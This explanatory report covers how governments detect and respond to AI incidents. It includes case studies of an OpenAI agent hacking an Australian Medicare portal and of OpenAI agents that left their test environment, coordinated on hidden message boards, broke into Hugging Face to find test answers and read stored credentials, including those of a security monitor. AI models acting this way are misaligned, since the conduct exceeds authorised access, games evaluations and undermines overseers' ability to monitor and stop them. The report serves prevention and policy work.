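# How governments can detect and prevent destabilising AI incidents: monitoring, early warning and civilian preventive measures

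## What early warning of AI incidents means

Early warning of AI incidents means detecting that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is about to cause serious harm, or that someone is about to use one to cause it, and telling a person who can still act. Warning developed as a branch of military intelligence, and its main task during the Cold War was to warn of a surprise Soviet attack. Governments now run civilian versions for storms and epidemics, and at least one has added AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

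The events that worry officials include an AI agent breaking into a ministry's network, an attack on a power grid that AI helped to plan, and a fabricated video that starts a riot. A government that learns of such an event from the news can only respond to the damage. To prevent or limit the damage, it needs information earlier, and private companies hold much of that information.

### Incidents, near misses and destabilising incidents

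An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. This shortens a definition that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Their version names four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
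- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The harm may be indirect, and misuse counts as much as malfunction.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a last-minute safeguard. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "AI hazards", a wider category that includes anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. A badly secured AI system is a hazard from the day its owner switches it on, but a near miss occurs only when something happens that nearly causes harm.

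A destabilising incident is an AI incident serious enough to threaten national security, essential services or public order. Other severity labels tend to depend on casualties and financial damage. *Emergency Response Measures* sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), uses a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI agent that copied the files of a country's security service would plainly threaten national security but might meet neither threshold.

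A first awkward case for these definitions is a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline. Such errors were common before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The testers did not measure how many votes were lost as a result. A wrong answer that nobody acts on is a near miss, but it becomes an AI incident if a voter misses the deadline because of it. In countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, Perset and Aranda would class the harm as disruption of that infrastructure; elsewhere, they would class it as harm to communities.

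Several thousand lost votes in a close district could be destabilising if the loser disputes the result, even though one lost vote would not be and no single AI answer marks the point where the trouble began. Perset and Aranda allow for small incidents adding up to a serious one. Gomez and colleagues tested eight escalation criteria on ten documented incidents and found that rules built around single events miss accumulating harm. They propose tracking the rate of harm and raising the alarm when it departs abnormally from its baseline.

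The second case is an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, which enters a government server and does no damage. By the definitions, this is a near miss. On the first day, however, officials know only that something got in, and they cannot rule out damage until someone investigates. If the agent read citizens' medical records, the event was an incident, because it violated their rights. If it collected passwords, the harm may come later. A warning system therefore has to treat the entry as possibly destabilising until someone has shown that it is not. Such entries have already happened outside government. Small Wars Journal (2026) recounts that, after an autonomous AI attack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three in which its models had got into the systems of outside organisations.

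Finally, suppose a fabricated photograph of a burning refinery pushes share prices down for an hour, until the owner denies the fire and prices recover. This is fairly clearly an AI incident, because people who sold at the bottom lost money, and Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property. It is probably not destabilising if prices simply recover, but it probably is if the fall sets off a run on a bank. The official who has to judge which is happening sees the same falling prices in both cases.

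### The warning chain and its time condition

Early warning is an assessment that reaches someone able to act before the harm occurs or spreads. A warning chain of six steps connects the first sign to the action.

1. Detection: a person or a monitoring tool notices a sign of trouble.
2. Reporting: whoever noticed it tells a public body.
3. Intake: that body logs the report, checks that it is genuine and sends it to the right desk.
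4. Assessment: analysts judge what is going on, how bad it could get and how soon.
5. Decision: an official with the authority to act chooses whether to do so.
6. Measure: someone carries out a preventive measure, a civilian step that averts or limits the harm, and the step takes effect.

Proctor (2024) reports in *The Warning Renaissance* that the CIA has called such a process a "fragile chain of warning", because a break at any link can make the whole chain fail. The first two links are unusually weak for AI. Gomez and colleagues observe that for most types of AI incident, only the developer can see the danger before harm occurs, and that developers have the least institutional incentive to report it.

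A chain can also fail with every link intact, because it is slow. Start a clock when the first sign exists, whether or not anyone has seen it. The warning is useful only if

detection + reporting + intake + assessment + decision + measure < time to harm,

where each word on the left stands for the time that step takes. The same condition has a second form. Lead time is the time between a warning reaching a decision-maker and the harm it concerns, so it equals the time to harm minus the first four steps. The warning helps if the lead time is longer than the decision and the measure together. Proctor, after reviewing decades of writing on warning and consulting practitioners, lists this among its basic principles: decision-makers need time both to make a decision and to enact it.

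Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into a regional water company's systems, and the agent shuts down the pumps 60 hours after its first traceable probe.

| Step | What happens | Hours taken | Hours since first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The AI developer's monitoring flags the group's account | 20 | 20 |
| Reporting | The developer's lawyers clear a report to the government | 12 | 32 |
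| Intake | A night desk works out which agency should have it | 6 | 38 |
| Assessment | Analysts identify the target and the likely aim | 10 | 48 |
| Decision | An official approves a request to the water company | 8 | 56 |
| Measure | The company cuts remote access to its pumps | 9 | 65 |

The warning reaches the official at hour 48, which leaves a lead time of 12 hours before the pumps stop. Making the decision and cutting the connection would take 17 hours, so the company would cut it five hours too late.

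If the developer had agreed in advance that its security staff could telephone a duty officer without waiting for the lawyers, reporting would take 2 hours instead of 12. The total would fall to 55 hours and the company would be safe with five hours to spare, without earlier detection or better analysis. But if the attackers had a stronger model that needed 30 hours to reach the pumps, the warning would arrive at hour 38 even with the faster reporting, eight hours after the water had stopped. Even an instant decision would then be too late to help this company, though the warning could still protect the next one on the attackers' list.

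In practice, officials can only estimate a range for the time to harm at the start, and a chain of steps just fast enough for the typical attack will be too slow for about half of attacks. Some of the steps can overlap, for instance if the water company prepares to disconnect while the analysts are still working. Shortening the assessment also saves hours but causes more false alarms.

### Strategic and tactical warning

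The water company needed tactical warning, which is notice that a particular event is under way or about to start. Strategic warning is notice that a capability is coming, before anyone has used it for harm. The terms come from intelligence work. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's school for analysts, Davis (2003) writes that tactical warning aims to identify when, where and how a specific attack will happen, while strategic warning describes a danger in broader terms, early enough for a government to decide how to prepare.

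*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a good example of strategic warning. While developing a model, a company finds that the model can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own in simulated computer systems. This capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate work and serious attacks. The company tells a government coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect essential services from cyberattack. CISA confirms that the model can find certain weaknesses in older systems, then arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find and patch those weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

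All six steps are present, but no attack has begun and there is no known attacker. The time to harm here is how long it takes someone hostile to get a similar model, through a public release, a theft or a rival developer catching up. That may take months, which is long enough for repairs that no one could make during an intrusion.

Davis argues that governments need strategic warning because they can never wholly avoid tactical surprise. A homeowner cannot know which night a burglar will come but can fit better locks. Strategic warning also makes tactical warning faster, because people can negotiate the right to telephone the duty officer, or to cut a pump's remote connection, before a crisis. However, governments may not act adequately on strategic warning. On Davis's reading of the public record before the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning and policy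 officials received and believed it, but the government did not take protective measures that matched the warning. This kind of failure to act on a warning that has been received is called a warning-response gap.

Proctor would drop this pair of terms because writers have confused one another by defining them differently. Some draw the line by imminence, some by the rank of the decision-maker, and some by whether missiles have been launched. This is a fair criticism of military usage, but the line is easier to draw for AI because one kind of warning comes from tests of a model's abilities and the other from traces of an actual event.

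A more harmful habit is to expect that the evidence will become clear with time. The CIA's *Strategic Warning* describes the belief, long influential in the United States, that intelligence will issue its most definite warning in the last hours or days before an attack. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, treats the expectation of clear and infallible detail as a mistake that pervades the Department of Defense. Proctor reproduces a model from the department's own warning handbook in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes less ambiguous. In the 30-hour version of the water attack, an official who waited for certainty would not have it until the attack had affected the water supply.

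Strategic warnings also go out of date, and in 2026 they do so quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, finds that the model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents succeeded on their own 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. A government that spent those seven months turning a March assessment into a preventive measure would have prepared for agents half as likely to complete such a task as those it faced in October.

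### Forecasting, incident reporting and emergency response

Strategic warning resembles forecasting and draws on good forecasts. A forecaster succeeds by being right, but Davis holds that the goal of warning is to limit damage and that predictive accuracy is only a means to it. If the water company cuts its remote access in time and the pumps keep running, the warning has succeeded even though the prediction that they would stop was false. An analyst may also be right to warn of an unlikely attack if it would do enough damage. Unlike a forecast, which can simply be published, a warning has to persuade a particular person. Proctor repeats the retort "You warned me, but you didn't convince me," which is attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser.

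In incident reporting, a company or a victim mostly tells an authority what has already gone wrong, so that others can learn from it. The FAS memo calls this valuable but separate from early warning about capabilities, which is meant to prevent the most serious incidents or reduce their effects in advance. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the rules as they stood in April 2026 and found that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act in most cases require a report only after harm has occurred, and that no binding AI framework required near misses to be reported. Under such rules, the agent that moved through a government server without causing harm might never appear in a report. International aviation rules, by contrast, require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. Reports of past harm can still warn other potential victims if they arrive in time.

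Emergency response starts once harm has arrived or nobody can stop it, as when engineers restart the pumps and the army delivers bottled water. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early study of the US government's readiness, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) separated early warning from response by asking, for each threat, how officials would detect it and what they could then do. The boundary is unclear in practice, most of all for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot stop or reverse it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

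### The public bodies involved

Three kinds of public body do much of this work.

- An AI security institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and advises the government on what it finds.
- An intelligence assessment centre combines secret and open information into judgements for ministers and senior officials.
- A computer emergency response team (CERT) takes in reports of intrusions, helps the victims contain them and alerts other likely targets.

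The institute is best placed to give strategic warning, because it may examine a model before the public can use it. Tactical warning of an intrusion is more likely to come through the CERT, whose staff hear from the organisations under attack. The assessment centre can contribute to both, and it reports regularly to decision-makers.

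## Where the warning was lost in two incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The national cyber security centre heard about it after 88 days, and the country's AI Safety Institute after 92. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, about six weeks after an OpenAI team had noticed the first signs of trouble. Neither incident was destabilising, but the public record of both includes enough dates to work out how long most steps in the warning chain took.

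### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in Europe and America), it hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

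The harm was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age reported in September. But OpenAI did not tell the government about the incident for the first 83 days, so no official could assess the harm during that time.

| Step | What ended it | Date | Days taken | Share of total |
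|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 12 August | 54 | 55.7% |
| Reporting | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 | 29.9% |
| Intake | Staff find the email | 11 September | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Assessment | Staff confirm the flaw | 15 September | 3.5 | 3.6% |
| Passing the warning up | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber bodies learn of it | 19 September | 4 | 4.1% |
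| Public announcement | The Prime Minister tells the press | 24 September | 5 | 5.2% |
| Total | | | 97 | 100% |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days, or 86%. Telling the public is not strictly part of the warning chain, and if the count stops when the Prime Minister's office knew, OpenAI's share rises to 90%. The split between the first two rows is slightly uncertain, because OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but may have found it some days earlier. In that case, detection was a little faster and reporting a little slower.

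Detection took longest because nobody was looking during the first month. OpenAI started a retrospective review of its agents' behaviour only after the Hugging Face incident, which it traced to its own models on 20 July, and might never have found the Medicare incident otherwise. The search therefore could not start for the first 31 days. It then took at most 23 days, through what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs.

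OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. No rule required it to do so sooner. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament in October that notification was at their discretion. OpenAI also had access to a much more senior contact than the one it chose. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Marles travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman may not have known about the breach by then, but the company's security team had known for at least three weeks.

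OpenAI finally sent the warning at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address where the public sends cybersecurity tips. It described the message as notice of a "security vulnerability", but also explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and had used it to read program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

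Services Australia's cyber operations centre works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox in a "daily sweep". Nobody noticed the email on Thursday, so that day's sweep either missed it or did not happen. Staff found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to triage it. On Monday they started checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's head of information security told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". Staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

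That wording may have delayed the response. An agency that receives many tips about potential vulnerabilities can reasonably queue them for verification. But an AI agent that has already got into a government server is an intrusion, and the agency should first phone OpenAI to ask what else the agent accessed. The email contained facts that showed an intrusion, but its heading suggested a potential vulnerability. Services Australia was also not well prepared for a serious incident. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) describes an audit from two years earlier, in which the Australian National Audit Office rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

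By Monday, four days after the email, staff were repairing and hardening the portal without waiting for a minister. Other agencies needed the warning too, since the same agent or a similar one might have visited them, but passing it on took longer. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre on 15 September. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, whose job is to bring agencies together in such cases, learned four days later, along with the AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

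Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said the gap between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The delay from the unread email alone was three and a half times as long as that, and OpenAI's 29 days were about 70 times as long. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have been the only party that knew of this flaw. But an attacker with a similar model could presumably have found it too, and the portal was an old system that the government has since decided to replace.

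Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepts that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better. It calls the breach a new kind of cyber incident and offers to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. It has also said that the access was unintentional and that it learned of the breach only in August.

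### Hugging Face

In the second incident, OpenAI's models left their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and entered other companies' systems, mainly to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's longer technical report, adds the alert of 27 June.

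| Date | What happened | Who knew, and what they did | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software service | Nobody notices | 60 before |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees both, but the runs continue | About 45 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff trace it to the agents and let the evaluation continue | 14 before |
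| 5 July | The agents' activity has caused an outage | The security team opens an incident and repairs the service; evaluations then resume | 6 before |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody at OpenAI notices | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | It does not know who was responsible | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping evaluations | 8 after |
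| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | It notifies Hugging Face and goes public on 21 July | 9 after |

Measured from the note of 12 May, the time to harm was 60 days. Detection took about two weeks, which left some 45 days to tell the right person, decide and stop a run. Stopping a run should take hours at most. The chain still failed, even though 45 days is far longer than the water company's 60 hours.

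The people who ran the July response were not those who had seen the signs in late May, and the earlier group's knowledge did not reach them in a usable form. OpenAI writes that neither the agents' message board nor the significance of their communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July. Those leaders treated the outage as a security matter, and their team closed a known route to higher access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. These steps addressed the security of one piece of software, but not why the company's models were attacking it or where else they had been. The rebuild also happened to wipe the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

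The decision of 27 June is harder to attribute to missing information. The on-call staff had traced the alert to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, so they knew roughly what was happening, but they judged that it did not justify stopping an evaluation. A better sensor would not have closed this warning-response gap inside the company.

Hugging Face detected the break-in but could not identify the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI had records of everything its agents had done but had not connected them to the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an alert about its own network. The agents had been at work in that network since 13 July. They ended up with administrator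 access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If someone at OpenAI had read the disclosure the day it was published and checked the company's running cybersecurity evaluations against it, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they got that far.

The early signs are less well documented than the attack itself. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The signs of late May, 27 June and 5 July came earlier, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of them. That account is at least unflattering to the company, which concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response and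 says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

### Which fix would have shortened which delay

The remedies for the two incidents differ because nobody looked in the Medicare case, whereas in the Hugging Face case several people looked but nobody put together what they had seen.

The obvious remedy for the 54 days of undetected access in Australia is to monitor agents while they run. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the July evaluations. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors on this type of behaviour with hindsight, and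 the next incident may look different.

Even a good monitor would probably not have prevented the Medicare portal breach. The agent seems to have moved from its failed attempt at the health institute to its successful one at the portal within about an hour, and only an automatic stop could have acted in time. But with an alert on 19 June, OpenAI would have known, 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents were breaking into outside systems. The Medicare breach was a warning of the July attack, but OpenAI had not read the logs that recorded it.

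A legal reporting deadline would have shortened the second delay. With a deadline of 72 hours after discovery, for example, the 29 days would have become 3, and the Prime Minister's office would have known after 66 days instead of 92. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no incentive to look for incidents and arguably discourages it slightly from looking.

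The government's own delays were minor compared with these, but it should still fix them, because they would make up a larger share of the total if developers became faster. Suppose that OpenAI had caught the agent within a day and reported it within three more days. The Prime Minister's office would then have known after 13 days, and the government would have been responsible for nine of them. A staffed intake desk would have saved a day and a half on the unread email and perhaps two more days over the weekend. An escalation threshold that sent any suspected entry by an AI agent straight to the National Cyber Security Coordinator could have removed most of the rest of the nine days.

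OpenAI could have gained the most time, about 45 days, in late May with a rule that any unauthorised internet access by a model be reported immediately to someone with the power to stop the run. The company says it now has clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The rule on restarts is relevant to 5 July, when evaluations resumed before anyone understood why the agents were behaving as they did.

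OpenAI has also made pausing the default for the most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders knew that day's alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause, but only if somebody had rated the alert among the most severe. Staff who did not think the activity worth stopping might not have given it that rating.

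To shorten the final gap, between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's recognition of its own agents, victims need a way to pass technical traces of an intrusion to AI developers, who can search their logs for a match. That could have saved up to four days. A government could run such an exchange and would benefit from it. A government that relied on public statements in July would have learned of the intrusion after five days, and would have learned only after ten that AI agents from a leading developer had carried it out.

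### The Australian review

The Australian government announced a rapid review on the day it disclosed the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked for recommendations in five areas:

- reporting requirements, including thresholds and pathways;
- roles, information-sharing and escalation within government;
- what AI companies must disclose and how they must cooperate during an incident;
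- whether existing offences and penalties are an adequate deterrent;
- the security of government networks against AI.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not release the review's findings or report, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. Much of what outsiders know about the nine days comes from the emails and messages, which the government tabled on 23 November at a senator's request.

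The third recommendation, which bears most directly on the delays, asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among other things. Some headlines made it sound stronger, and Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text sets no reporting rule or start date.

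The government has said it will go further than the text. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a report in the Guardian, lists six obligations under consideration for AI companies:

- keeping safety controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identifying and managing serious risks;
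- notifying the government promptly of incidents;
- allowing independent assessment of models;
- publishing safety frameworks;
- responding to changes in standards and rules.

Prompt notification is aimed at the 29 days, and the duty to keep controls in place during development is aimed at the 54 days. The duty to keep controls in place is probably more valuable, because the agent that entered the portal was internal and no customer had ever used it.

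Another recommendation is that the Attorney-General's and Home Affairs departments, with the federal police, consider a separate offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. This could also make companies look harder for breaches, because a developer that had not taken reasonable precautions could be liable whether or not it had noticed the breach. But a company facing prosecution might keep quiet about what it finds. The government seems aware of this risk, and Head Topics reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report in time. A parliamentary committee has since recommended similar protection and clear reporting deadlines, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

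OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027. National standards due by the end of 2026 should specify how a company must notify the government of an incident, though officials have not yet said how quickly it must do so.

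## What diplomatic early warning can and cannot do for AI

Foreign ministries have tried to predict wars for decades. An official building a warning system for AI may well start from their systems, because the staff, the contacts and the habit of writing warnings already exist. These systems are fairly good at identifying which countries are at risk over the next few years, but they are poor at predicting when violence will start, and they do worse still in countries that have been peaceful. Both weaknesses matter more for AI than for war.

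### Embassies, indices and forecasts

The oldest source of warning is people in the country itself. Diplomats report home on local politics, and some organisations send missions to observe and report. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and the United States, had monitors in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 who reported on ceasefire violations almost daily. Its Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna collects such reports and alerts member states. Observers notice things that datasets don't record, such as a change of mood in a garrison town, but they need governments' consent to be there. The Ukraine mission closed after Russia refused to extend its mandate.

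The European Union combines statistics with reports from its delegations, which are in effect its embassies. The Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning* describes the starting point, an index of 140 countries. For each country, a model estimates the probability of violent conflict over the next four years and how many people it might kill, then multiplies the two. The model uses 22 variables, including democracy, income, child mortality and past conflict. A conflict counts once it kills at least 25 people in a calendar year.

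Under the European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023), officials combine the index's country ranking with intelligence assessments each year and propose up to 20 countries or regions for analysis. Directors cut the list to ten at most, partly based on where the EU has influence, and departments can request up to five more during the year. The EU delegation in each chosen country then leads the analysis, usually the following year, and drafts an action plan. Monitoring continues for two years after selection.

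*Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (2022), a survey by the Dutch research institute HCSS, classifies the EU's product as a risk assessment, not a prediction. That seems right, since a four-year risk score can't guide decisions about what to do next week. For shorter-term warning, the EU's diplomatic service scans media reports and expert briefings for signs of trouble up to six months ahead.

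VIEWS, a system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, comes closer to a weather forecast. Every month it predicts deaths in conflicts that involve a state for each of the next 36 months, both for countries and for squares of 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East, according to PRIO's page *VIEWS*. Germany's foreign ministry has its own forecasting unit, PREVIEW. The ministry also paid for a contest among VIEWS-style models, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024).

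| System | Main data | Updated | Looks ahead | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU risk index | 22 social, political and economic variables | Yearly | 1 to 4 years | 0.88 to 0.92 out of 1 for 2017–2020 |
| VIEWS | Records of conflict deaths, among other data | Monthly | 1 to 36 months | 7 of the 10 deadliest countries in 2024, 6 of 10 in 2023 |
| PRIO's long-range model | Poverty, education, population, conflict history | Published once, in 2011 | To 2050 | Nearly 70% of wars in 2010–2018, at a 30% threshold |

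### What the accuracy figures hide

The long-range model has had the fairest test, because its forecasts were published before the outcomes were known. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared them with what happened up to 2018. If a forecast counts as a warning when it gives war a probability of at least 50%, the model predicted 30% of wars, with false positives of 0.6%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these figures to nearly 70% and 3.5%.

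In 1,000 country-years, 150 of them with a war, the higher threshold would produce about 45 correct warnings and five false ones, and miss 105 wars, if the false positive rate is a share of the peaceful country-years. The lower threshold would produce about 105 correct warnings and 30 false ones, and miss 45 wars. Most officials would probably prefer the lower threshold. The original paper, *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050*, had reported that its model caught 79% of wars at this threshold, with a false positive rate of 8.5%, when tested on earlier data, so the real forecasts caught somewhat fewer wars but also gave fewer false warnings.

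These are good numbers, but wars last for years, so a model can use a country's current war to predict war there next year without containing anything useful about how wars begin. When Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues (2022) tested the EU index's variables one at a time in *The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022*, past and current conflict predicted far better than anything else. Their scores of 0.88 and 0.92 (the report's tables are inconsistent about which belongs to the test years) measure how well the model identifies country-years with conflict, including conflict that was already under way. The index's yearly update also comes out a month or two before the definitive figures for the previous year.

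In the VIEWS contest, teams from 13 institutions forecast conflict deaths for July 2024 to June 2025. By February 2025, according to PRIO, the organisers' own benchmark was leading more elaborate models. The benchmark, Conflictology, essentially predicts that the coming months will resemble the past year.

A government most needs warning when the coming months will not resemble the past year. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) acknowledges that a single predicted number is not very informative just before large-scale violence in a place with little history of it, because the best single guess there is usually close to zero. The organisers therefore asked for a range of possible outcomes and their likelihoods. An official who learns that ten deaths are likely next month, with a small chance of 1,000, can prepare for 1,000. But even a good forecast of this kind will not give the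 day violence will start. Nygård and colleagues write that their model often predicts that a war will occur but not when, and it failed to predict the wars in Libya and Syria that followed the Arab Spring of 2011.

Speed makes this worse, and *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) calls fast developments a major challenge for the field. In its example from Nigeria, the army began an offensive against the armed group Boko Haram in February 2015, one month into the forecast period. Violence fell, but the model kept predicting it. The paper reasonably argues that the long-term danger remained and that resources sent there might not have been wasted. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) chooses six-month forecasts and suggests that three months may be too short for a warning system. The Hugging Face incident took two months from the first note an agent left to the break-in.

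### When the warning arrives and nobody acts

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled headquarters in New York. An informant had told him of hidden weapons and an order to register the capital's Tutsi, which the informant believed was preparation for killing them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters replied that a raid would exceed the mission's mandate and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose party ran the militia involved. The genocide began on 7 April and killed at least half a million people.

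The lead time was 86 days, and the proposed measure needed a day and a half. Better detection would not have helped, because the failure was in the decision about how to respond. George and Holl (1997) made this gap between warning and response a subject in its own right in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. They attribute it partly to the fact that a leader who takes a warning seriously then has to decide what to do, and the choices may all be unpleasant. In early 1994 UN officials were thinking of Somalia, where 18 American soldiers had died in a raid three months earlier.

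Later researchers have been less critical of the people who received the warnings. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, in *Warning about War* (2020), treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of who sends it, how they phrase it or what the recipient already believes. They also caution that hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Dallaire's cable relied on one informant whom nobody in New York had met, but it described a danger that a cautious office could have checked, so these arguments only partly excuse its recipients.

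There is still a gap between warning and action. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Brussels where speakers said that policy responses were often reactive and that money for early action was short. One speaker cited a study with the International Monetary Fund which found that a dollar spent on preventing conflict saved up to 103 dollars later. If that figure is even roughly right, prevention is a good investment and governments have other reasons for holding back.

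Bressan (2024), in *The power and limits of data for peace*, also argues that the EU system's weakness comes after the analysis, where it lacks a mechanism to keep preventive action going. Bressan recommends following the example of storm and flood warning, where agencies agree beforehand what each warning will trigger and set money aside for it. They choose the action first and then the data and forecast period that suit it, whereas many organisations hire data analysts before deciding what the analysis is for.

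An AI warning system can copy that order of work directly. The need is greater for AI because acting on a warning may mean shutting off a service that millions use, or quarrelling with a company the government wants to attract, on evidence that few officials can judge for themselves. A minister who first hears about these choices during an incident will probably delay.

### Five assumptions, tested

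Conflict warning works as well as it does because wars build up slowly, they happen in a known place between known parties, there are many past examples, much of the evidence is public, and there is usually a government to talk to. AI incidents vary in how many of these features they have.

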